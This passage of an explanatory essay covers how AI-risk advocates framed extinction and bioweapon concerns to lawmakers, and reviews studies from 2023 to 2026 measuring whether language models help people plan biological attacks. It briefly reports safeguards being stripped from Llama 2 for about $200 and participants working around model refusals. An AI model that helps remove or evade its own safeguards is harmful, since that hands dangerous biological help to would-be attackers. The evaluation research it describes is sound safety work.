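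The openness was also shallow. Many staff were glad that someone else was thinking about extinction but had no plans to work on it themselves. About one office in ten was considering writing AI legislation or taking a major part in someone else's. Orpheus counted about four people who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help pass a law. Staff who answer an email about AI are likely to be more interested than those who ignore it, and, as Orpheus noted, they are supposed to be kind to visitors. The meetings are good evidence that staff would listen to an advocate who raised extinction, but weak evidence that Congress would have legislated on it.

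Some discouragement came from other advocates. Orpheus consulted between 10 and 20 people who worked on AI governance before going to Washington. Several were encouraging, most were unsure, and one fairly prominent person told Orpheus not to go. Many feared that clumsy newcomers would damage the cause. Orpheus found this fear reasonable but thought the resulting culture discouraged people from saying plainly what they believed.

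Later advocates described the risks directly. Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, which campaigns about extinction risk, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she said her organisation's method was to be clear and honest about the risks. Some lawmakers assumed that engineers had programmed whatever an AI system did. She found that explaining how developers train models, rather than writing their behaviour line by line, prepared people for the idea of losing control. Contrary to her expectations, she generally found little difference between the parties.

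Her briefings took place in another country, after two more years of public discussion about AI, so they don't prove that the same approach would have worked in Washington in 2023. In early 2023 only a handful of members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The number has since reached 40, according to *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Congress therefore had very little experience of the subject when Amodei spoke, perhaps partly because so few people had brought it up.

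### Biology as an entry point

Amodei told the senators that long-term risks are hard for policymakers to handle because they are abstract and distant. Anthropic thought policymakers might do better to start with nearer dangers, which would "serve as practice" for the distant ones.

He recommended that Congress require new models to pass safety tests during training and before release. The tests would prioritize national security dangers such as biological risks, and could also measure whether an autonomous system can escape control. Once an agency had testers, legal authority and access to models, it could add a test for a new danger far more easily than Congress could pass a new law.

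Not all of the practice transfers, since screening DNA orders teaches an agency little about detecting deception in a model. Congress would also have to widen the rules later, and Amodei could not promise that it would.

It is harder to establish how many people reasoned this way. Eli Tyre, who had spoken to people in AI policy while helping to evaluate a grant, gave the clearest description in an online comment in October 2023. He thought most people who used biological weapons to argue for regulation sincerely believed in the danger. But he guessed that many of them worried more about AI systems taking over, and led with biology because it was "more defensible" and easier for others to take seriously. His comment is a useful lead, though he named nobody, said he was far from the action, and expected some of these people to deny it or say they didn't know which risk was greater.

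The people who can be identified had different reasons. Casagrande had worked on biological weapons professionally and had little need to use them as a stand-in for another concern. Orpheus was mainly concerned with extinction and gave loss of control less emphasis than seemed right in hindsight, but the account includes no claim that biology took its place.

Amodei falls somewhere between them. He called the biological danger extraordinarily grave and expected it soon, which was reason enough to put it first. He also thought that preparing for it would help with loss of control.

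AI executives have kept warning about biological weapons since. Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026) reports that the heads of rival companies jointly warned Congress about them in June 2026. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called them the executives' biggest private fear. The executives would have had less reason to repeat the worry in private if it were only a way to get Congress's attention, though they may still have commercial reasons for wanting Congress to hear it.

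### Was it honest to lead with biology?

Tyre was responding to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), an essay published that month by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. They argued that hiding your beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever your intentions.

Leahy and Alfour's essay does not mention biology. It criticized people who privately thought a sane world would stop developing AGI, but who publicly supported weaker measures such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because a halt seemed politically impossible. Leahy and Alfour said this silence hurt those who did call for a halt. Politicians and others repeatedly told them they were a minority even within the AI safety community, which they believed was untrue. Each person who kept quiet to seem reasonable made it harder for the next person to speak.

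An adviser who fears an AI takeover most but talks only about bioterrorism may leave a senator thinking that bioterrorism is the main problem.

Tyre shared much of this concern but rejected the accusation. He wrote that people who warned about biological weapons "are not making up the danger", and that leaving things unsaid is normal in politics. He would call it a lie if someone who was asked directly about takeover implied that the risk was lower than they believed. Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, objected that most people would not use the word "lying" for what Leahy and Alfour described, and that accusing others of bad faith makes it almost impossible to reason with them. Another commenter noted that the heads of the leading laboratories had signed the extinction statement in May, so the fear was already public.

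The commenters tried Tyre's test on a real case. Senator Gary Peters had asked Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, about the danger from AGI and how soon it might matter. Matheny, who had raised concerns similar to Amodei's in Senate testimony that March, replied "I don't know", called the question really difficult, and recommended outside testing and monitoring of where large amounts of computing power go. Some commenters thought he must be more worried than this and had avoided saying so. Others thought he was expressing uncertainty about timing, which Peters had also asked about. Since none of them could show what Matheny privately believed, it is unclear whether he was being evasive.

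A senator who hears a sincere warning that AI might help someone make a biological weapon isn't deceived about the speaker's worry and can investigate it. But the senator may still be wrong about which danger the speaker thinks is greatest and what else the proposed law is for. Suppose the senator supports a testing agency because of biology alone. If later studies find that chatbots add little to a web search, the senator may reasonably vote to close the agency, without knowing that some of its supporters mainly wanted it to test for loss of control. One passage in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, an online discussion of the essay, similarly argues that people who don't focus on their greatest worries distort others' sense of what they think is important, even without bad intentions.

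Amodei's testimony largely avoids this problem. He told the senators that AI might threaten humanity as a whole, that he had signed the extinction statement, and that he thought it best to approach such risks indirectly. Someone who read only the headlines about biological weapons would have missed this, but he did not hide it. The objection applies more strongly to the unnamed advisers Tyre described, if he described them accurately.

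They may have had good reason to hold back. Tyre had heard second-hand that someone in Washington lost standing for admitting to serious worry about an AI takeover. He thought that people who worked with officials probably knew better than he did how officials would react. OliviaJ, who took part in the discussion of the essay, had once made complaints much like Leahy and Alfour's, but became more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington.

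Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, thinks policy groups that worried about seeming respectable were mistaken. In his view, most policymakers have never heard the case about extinction, and these groups have barely tested whether policymakers would resist it.

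## What did the biological uplift studies of 2023 and 2024 find?

By the end of 2024, researchers had neither found reliable evidence that chatbots helped people plan a biological attack better than the internet did nor ruled it out. Three trials compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet, and none found a statistically significant difference. Two of the trials were too small to rule out a gain that would worry a biosecurity official, and the third published no scores. Two exercises published in 2023 had no internet-only group, so they could not measure uplift.

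### The five studies

Kevin Esvelt of MIT co-wrote both of the 2023 papers. In June, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described the classroom exercise that had helped bring the subject to officials' attention. In October, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) reported on a hackathon with a model whose safeguards had been removed.

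The three controlled trials followed in 2024. In January, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported the final results of a RAND study in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) on January 31. In July, Meta described a similar test in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on a new family of open-weight models.

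| Study | Participants | Time | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, June 2023 | 9 to 12 people in three groups | One hour | None | Groups reported finding much of what an attacker would look for |
| Gopal and colleagues, October 2023 | 17 individuals | One to three hours | Llama 2 with its refusals and without them | Nobody found everything needed; one person came very close |
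| Mouton and colleagues, January 2024 | 12 teams of three, plus 3 extra teams | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | Internet only, or internet and one of two models | 3.52 without a model, 3.30 with one, out of 9 |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Up to five hours | Internet only, or internet and GPT-4 | Accuracy higher by 0.88 (experts) and 0.25 (students) out of 10; not significant |
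| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, July 2024 | Teams of two, number not given | Six hours | Internet only, or internet and Llama 3 | "No significant uplift"; no scores given |

### Exercises without an internet-only group

The MIT students had no technical background in the life sciences, though they had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. Each group shared one computer with access to GPT-4 and several other chatbots, and could search the web on their own phones and laptops. Soice and colleagues based their paper on what the groups reported after an hour.

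They concluded that chatbots would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet walk a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. They called the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and said they had published it because the results seemed concerning enough. The exercise lasted an hour and the students did not try to carry out anything they had read about, so it was limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

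The hackathon was more careful. Gopal and colleagues recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to play a terrorist who never hides his intentions. Everyone used two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. Meta had trained one to refuse harmful requests, and outside developers had retrained the other, for about $200, to answer anything. The organisers made a private list of the facts an attacker would need and checked the participants' chat logs against it.

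Meta's version refused almost every openly malicious request, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. All but one participant found the altered version much more useful, but no participant collected every fact on any of the listed routes in the one to three hours they had.

This experiment compared a model that refuses with one that doesn't. It is evidence of what happens when someone removes a model's refusals, which is why the paper later mattered in the dispute over open-weight models. It didn't measure what a model adds to a search engine, because every participant had a model. The MIT exercise had no comparison, so nobody knows how much its groups would have found with a search engine alone.

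The hackathon's organisers also tried the altered model themselves and found that it could supply every item the participants had missed. It could also guide a user along the easiest route in about half an hour, provided the user could recognise and ignore its wrong answers. The organisers could do this because they already knew the right answers, but beginners do not, and the participants wasted considerable time on facts and citations that the models had made up.

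Gopal and colleagues expected the objection that the information was already online. They argued that the model spared people the work of finding and understanding many separate documents, though they didn't claim it revealed anything unobtainable. They wrote, "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." On this view, someone who learns in an afternoon that an attack looks possible is more likely to attempt one. The researchers were thinking mainly of future models and used Llama 2 as a stand-in for more capable ones.

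That June, Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) had set out reasons to expect uplift. A model can combine many sources, explain them at a beginner's level, and point out things the user did not know to ask about. Sandbrink called it an open question, however, whether the models of the time taught such subjects better than a search engine. These reasons are plausible, but only a trial with an internet-only control group could test them.

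### Trials with an internet-only group

In a preliminary RAND report released in October 2023, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) said that models could produce concerning text but left its practical effect for later work. So when President Biden signed his executive order that month, no one had published a finished trial with an internet-only group.

The full study gave participants far more time than the others did. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack on behalf of one of four fictional clients, including a doomsday cult and a private military company. The researchers tried to give each team a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models well. For each client, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model that the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B, so there were four teams in each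 condition.

Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), first alone and then again after two days of discussion. A plan's "viability" was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). This penalises a plan that is strong on one side and very weak on the other. Scores of 3 and 3 give 3.0, while scores of 5 and 1 give only 2.2.

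Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, slightly better than the 3.30 average for teams with a model. Teams using LLM A averaged 3.64, and those using LLM B averaged 2.96. None of the plans was good enough for an attacker to use. Based on the chat logs and interviews, the models may have helped so little because LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google, while LLM B answered more readily but its users lost time checking its answers. One LLM B team told the researchers it had got the information it needed, but it received the lowest score of the 12.

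Three extra teams, all with a model, show how much the scores depended on the team members. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around model refusals, scored 5.24, the best result in the study. Mouton and colleagues attributed this score to the team's careful reading of the academic literature, not to the model. They also warned that its plan had skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The study had no internet-only team of beginners, so it cannot show whether a model helps beginners.

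OpenAI individually tested 50 experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A randomly chosen half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Participants answered five sets of questions, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. Each set concerned a different process, so that nobody would learn a complete route. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had red-teamed Claude for Anthropic, wrote the questions and the marking scheme, and its markers did not know who had used the model.

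Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. On completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41 points. OpenAI suspected that the completeness scores overstated the benefit, because a model writes long answers while people don't always write down everything they find. Participants with the model did not finish faster or find the questions easier.

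The trial can't show whether GPT-4 helps experts more than students, because the two groups used different versions. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, whereas the students had the public version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its refusals. GPT-4 appeared to help the experts more, the reverse of the concern about non-experts in the 2023 proposals, but the difference could come from the groups' training or from the refusals. The students also weren't really beginners. Their median age was 25, and OpenAI said they were more educated and experienced than it had expected.

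In Meta's trial, pairs of people, some with no formal training and others with moderate experience, had six hours to plan a fictional biological or chemical attack. Meta gave the pairs who used Llama 3 better tools than RAND or OpenAI had provided, including web search, a program for running code, and hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans at four stages of an attack. Meta found no significant uplift for either of the two model sizes it tested, or for biological and chemical scenarios taken separately. It judged the risk from releasing Llama 3 to be low. Meta's report omits the number of pairs, their scores, how much the scores varied, and whether the models refused any questions.

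### What "no significant difference" allows

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. For RAND's gap of 0.22 points, that probability, called the p-value, was 64%, so chance could easily explain the gap. This does not mean that the models made no difference, or that there is a 64% chance that they made none, because a small trial often misses a real difference.

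Take an invented trial in which 25 people use a model and 25 use only the internet, with scores out of 10. Suppose the standard deviation in each group is 2, which means that about two thirds of people score within 2 points of their group's average. Because each group is small, its average depends partly on who happened to be in it. The typical chance error in the difference between the two averages, called the standard error, is

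2 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.57 points.

The measured difference must be at least about twice the standard error, or 1.1 points, to count as significant. If a model truly added 1.1 points, the measured difference would fall below that threshold about half the time. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires a true gain of about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.6 points.

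If the model truly added 1 point, this trial would miss the gain about six times in ten, and it would miss smaller gains more often. Reliably detecting a gain of half a point would take about 250 people in each group.

OpenAI's four groups had 25 people each, and the company acknowledged that it could detect "only very large effect sizes". RAND's study had only four plans per condition. Mouton and colleagues estimated that it could detect a change of about 1 point, but this seems to be the smallest measured difference that would be statistically significant, so the study would still have missed a true 1-point gain about half the time. They thought that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. Halving the detectable difference usually takes four times as many participants, so the sample would need to be nearer twenty times larger.

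A 95% confidence interval shows how much uncertainty is left. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated trials. RAND did not report any intervals, but it printed the score of every plan in the main comparison, so a reader can work them out:

| RAND comparison with internet only | Measured difference | 95% interval (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Both models together | −0.22 | −1.2 to +0.8 |
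| LLM A | +0.12 | −1.8 to +2.0 |
| LLM B | −0.56 | −1.6 to +0.5 |

These figures are rough because there were so few plans. They are evidence against a large average benefit from the two models together, and against much benefit from LLM B. But an attacker could choose the better model, and the data are consistent with LLM A adding up to 2 points. That would raise the average plan from 3.5 to 5.5, which on RAND's scale is a change from significant flaws that need substantial revision to modest flaws that need some attention. Few people in biosecurity would call that meaningless, although a plan scoring 5.5 would still fall short of satisfactory.

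The main text of OpenAI's report gives averages without intervals. If its scores varied as much as those in the invented trial, the interval would run from about −0.3 to +2.0 for experts and from −0.9 to +1.4 for students. Neither interval would rule out a gain of one point. OpenAI also said it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous, so even a precise result would have been hard to interpret.

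Readers cannot calculate an interval for Meta's result. According to Meta's report, a preliminary study and a power analysis, the kind of calculation in the invented example, had ensured that the sample was large enough. That is reassuring only if we know how large a gain Meta wanted to detect, because a sample large enough to detect a 2-point gain can easily miss a 1-point gain.

### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

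Whether OpenAI's result was statistically significant depended on how the company analysed the data. Researchers who run many tests will get some significant results by luck. A common safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests each result must reach 0.5%. OpenAI tested several measures on five tasks in two groups, and nothing was significant after the correction. In a footnote, OpenAI said the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the company had tested only that, without adjustment. This almost certainly refers to the experts, because with 25 people per group, the students' gain of 0.25 points could be significant only if people's scores were almost identical.

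Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported public criticism of OpenAI's correction for multiple comparisons. The critics had a reasonable case, because the correction guards against false alarms, and OpenAI itself wrote that a missed danger in this field could be much worse than a false alarm. But a researcher who drops the correction after seeing the results can pick whichever measure came out best. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by naming total accuracy in advance as the main outcome, since a single test needs no correction. The experts' gain of 0.88 points is only weak evidence of real uplift.

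### How the results travelled

Much of the studies' caution was lost when people summarised them. RAND wrote in its abstract that using existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. That is true only if "measurably" is stressed, and the study measured plans, not attacks. Walsh quoted a stronger version, that large language models "do not increase the risk", and thought it might overstate what the researchers had found. On one online forum, the studies appeared under the headings *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability* and *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*. The RAND post did mention how much the scores depended on who was in each team.

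The RAND report is inconsistent. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of the models available in summer 2023, but a few pages later they wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Four plans per condition are too few to establish the first claim. The chat logs give it some support, because the researchers read them and found nothing important that the internet-only teams could not have looked up.

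### Participants, models and scoring

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., December 2024) was the most thorough review of this evidence. It compared the MIT, RAND and OpenAI studies with Anthropic's test of its Claude 3 model. Anthropic had found "minor uplift" but had not fully reported its methods. The review criticized small samples, the MIT study's lack of a baseline, and thin reporting, and concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biology. Several of its authors worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, which build language models.

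Their complaints about the methods are fair, but those methods can't support their conclusion that current models do "not meaningfully increase the risk" that someone could plan and carry out an attack, compared with the internet alone. If the studies were too small to detect a moderate gain, they couldn't rule one out either.

Peppin and colleagues also noted that Gryphon Scientific had been involved in all of these studies except the one at MIT. It designed and marked OpenAI's trial, and its managing director, Rocco Casagrande, co-wrote the report. Its role at RAND was smaller, where two of the eight people who scored the plans came from the firm. A mistake in Gryphon's idea of a good answer could therefore appear in several results. It's hard to see a motive for hiding uplift, though, since Casagrande had spent 2023 warning officials about the danger.

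Walsh was more interested in the scoring. In OpenAI's trial, participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that section, even if they described them correctly. OpenAI reasoned that failing a basic step would stop an attacker from going further. Walsh pointed out that the rule gives the same score to someone who made one early mistake and someone who knew nothing, so the scores hide what a model might have contributed. He suggested that researchers look at which steps people got wrong and why, which could also help them design safeguards.

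He also thought that OpenAI's results might not apply elsewhere because they came from a single scenario. He seems to have misread the study, since OpenAI describes five tasks on different processes. His complaint that RAND would not name its models is sounder. RAND wanted to avoid giving a false impression of any one product, but without the names nobody else can repeat the test or tell whether a newer model is better. RAND also barred teams from using printed books or the dark web, and it did not test models with their safeguards removed.

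This last point matters because the hackathon had shown that anyone could remove an open model's refusals for a few hundred dollars. The hackathon tested an unrestricted model but had no internet-only group. RAND had internet-only teams, but its models refused many questions. Only OpenAI's comparison of experts clearly had both an unrestricted model and an internet-only group, and it showed the largest gain. But experts were not the main concern of the 2023 proposals, and nobody reported a clear comparison between beginners with an unrestricted model and beginners with only the internet.

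Amodei had predicted in July 2023 that AI systems might fill in the missing steps within two or three years. Trials of that year's models could test whether those models already helped, but could not disprove his forecast. Mouton and colleagues left open whether the task was slightly or far beyond the models' abilities. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026) notes the age of RAND's models and the small number of participants in OpenAI's trial. It also finds that companies' other tests relied on expert judgement, without control groups or statistical thresholds fixed in advance.

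### Plans on paper and work in a laboratory

All five studies measured what people could find out or write down, and none had participants carry out a plan. An attacker would also need equipment, materials and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. OpenAI tried to account for some of this knowledge by awarding marks for details that experts usually leave unstated, but a person who can describe a technique may still fail at it.

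Peppin and colleagues made this their main objection. They described an attack as a chain of steps from intention to information to producing and releasing a biological agent. Help with information would matter little if nearly everyone failed at a later step. They cited an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials. One of their sources for this figure is Esvelt, whose MIT studies had helped to raise the alarm, so critics who think the skills are scarce and researchers who worry that AI will spread them were starting from the same estimate.

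The historical record also suggests that information is not the only obstacle. Mouton and colleagues found 36 attacks with biological weapons among the 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years, with a median of zero deaths in those 36. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material its participants found with ordinary searches. Since attacks had remained rare, the company inferred that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the obstacles.

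That inference weakens the case for treating a chatbot's answers as a grave danger in 2023, but it doesn't rule out that models could help in the laboratory. A model might be most useful for working out why an experiment failed, and trials based on written plans can't measure that help. If models can teach practical skills, the paper trials understated the uplift. Otherwise, a modest gain on paper may have made little practical difference.

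Researchers were only beginning to study this in 2024. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory had been testing since July how well GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks. Later trials, such as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), have found large gains on computer-based biology problems, but researchers still use planning exercises. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which beginners again produced a written plan, and cautions that the result "does not capture tacit knowledge".

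## Has later evidence strengthened the biological case?

Later evidence has greatly strengthened the claim that AI models know a lot of practical biology, but has given much less support to the claim that they can enable beginners to make a weapon. By spring 2025, one model outscored most virologists on a written test of laboratory problems. That summer, novices who used similar models for eight weeks were no more likely to complete a set of laboratory tasks than novices who had only the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards in the same months, before anyone had the laboratory results.

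### A test for virologists

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in spring 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments and leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 172 of the 279 questions include an image that the person or model has to interpret.

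Each question on the test lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects exactly the true ones. Someone guessing would have 1 chance in 16 with four statements and 1 in 1,024 with ten. The virologists who took the test had 15 to 30 minutes per question, could consult anything except colleagues and language models, and averaged about 22%.

OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities. The result shocked Jasper Götting of SecureBio and his team, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, because they had designed the test to probe hands-on knowledge. Götting came to think that people call such knowledge tacit because nobody can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of practice to connect them, whereas a model can.

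This is better evidence than anyone had in 2023, when specialists were mostly grading chatbots' answers one by one. But virologists averaged 22%, so a model can beat nearly all of them and still get many questions wrong. The test also describes each problem in an expert's words. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it well enough to get a useful answer.

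### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, the first time it had applied those safeguards to a model. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes the threshold as covering models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them.

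Anthropic's policy required the safeguards unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold, which it could no longer do for Opus 4. It had not determined that Opus 4 reached the threshold.

One reason for the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 was a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and lists no such trial for the other six companies it compared. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that Opus 4 had performed at a "significantly greater" level than Google search and earlier models (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

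That result is more worrying than those of the 2024 trials, and it is more relevant to a determined attacker because the model was unrestricted. But the groups were tiny, the participants only wrote plans, and it is unclear whether Kaplan meant "significantly" in the statistical sense.

OpenAI followed on 17 July. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) described a model that could browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, its rating for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. It soon treated GPT-5 the same way, for the same reason. SecureBio ran the outside biology tests on ChatGPT agent, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

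These decisions are good evidence that the companies could no longer rule the danger out. People often cite them as evidence that the danger had arrived, but they support that claim only weakly.

Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial that summer, explained the companies' difficulty in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. As long as models scored below experts on biology tests, a company could use the scores as reassurance. Once models scored higher, the tests could no longer show whether a model was dangerous, and a laboratory trial took far longer than a company would wait before a release. His team of four needed more than a year and $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out during the trial.

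### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people recruited around Boston, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well, without the usual safety filters.

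Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had a stocked laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocols. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models.

The tasks modelled the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Before the trial began, the researchers specified that their main measure would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rate for each task.

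| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed the core tasks, five without models and four with them. One or two lucky participants could have reversed the order.

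The models probably helped with cell culture. The difference between the groups just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. Participants with models also succeeded about six days sooner. They got further on nearly every step of the other tasks, even when they didn't finish.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62, and about an 85% probability that AI helped at all. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

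The trial also had too few participants to detect a modest gain reliably. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So the result is good evidence against the large gain they had expected, but poor evidence against a modest one.

Participants' work was easier than an attacker's in that they did not have to find equipment, buy materials or connect the tasks into one project, but harder in that they had only 156 hours and could not study at home.

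### Why people gained less than the test scores suggested

Novices did much better with models when the whole task took place at a computer. Researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and other organisations gave 57 people difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate. This figure appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.4 times as high.

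Novices averaged 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test with language models and 5% without them, while experts scored 22%. The gain from using models is too large to dismiss, even though only ten people, none from a scientific field, took the written tests and some participants in the study had experience testing language models.

In one exercise, models did not improve scores on a long virology problem. Participants, who were all given the key scientific paper, scored 53% with models and 58% without. The researchers suspected that the paper had already provided much of the help a model would give, although mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the result. If they are right, much of the benefit elsewhere came from finding and assembling information. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of both kinds of trial, likewise suggests that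 uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

Part of the gap came from how people used the models. In the computer study, models working alone often outscored novices using them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports the same problem in medicine, where models alone identified the right conditions in 94.9% of cases, while members of the public using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph, which might have helped a model spot a problem. But people who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, so extra use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

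#### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge explains some of the rest. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because it is easier to learn sterile technique or the look of healthy cells by watching someone.

How far attackers' inexperience protects the public depends on which skills they need. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, distinguish muscle memory, judgement that experts could write down but usually don't, and knowledge that a team holds collectively. They argue that people can learn basic techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience is a poor defence.

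The trial gives them partial support. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. But fewer than one in five in either group assembled the DNA or produced the virus after eight weeks in a laboratory equipped for them. Some might have succeeded with more time.

#### Wrong answers

People failed for reasons besides poor laboratory technique. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to work out which pieces to use, which they could have done entirely at the computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who asked for materials as choosing correctly, because the right pieces were somewhere on their lists.

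The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 people used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. The models had often given bad advice. Of the 29 people who could have succeeded, 12 did, or 41%. That rate is probably too high for the whole group, because people who chose the right pieces and method may have been more capable in general. But the finding undermines the idea that the trial measured a fixed barrier of manual skill.

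Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. The researchers expect that a new trial could show more uplift.

Newer models still make mistakes that a beginner would not notice. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested whether models could plan complete DNA assembly projects. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model and the strongest tested, wrote a usable protocol 27% of the time and failed 14 of 50 protocol tasks even with ten attempts at each. It seldom lacked basic knowledge. An experienced biologist would routinely catch its errors, so the same flawed plan is more useful to an expert than to a novice.

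Test scores and human results also differed for Beam, a model its developers described in November 2026. It was among the best on the text-only part of the virology test, but the developers' small trial with beginners, also done on paper, found no material uplift.

#### The hardest step

A hypothetical example illustrates Peppin and colleagues' point about the chain of steps. If someone has a 90% chance of working out a plan, a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 20% chance of releasing the result effectively, the overall chance is 0.9%. A model that guaranteed a working plan would raise it only to 1%, whereas one that doubled the chance of success in the laboratory would raise it to 1.8%.

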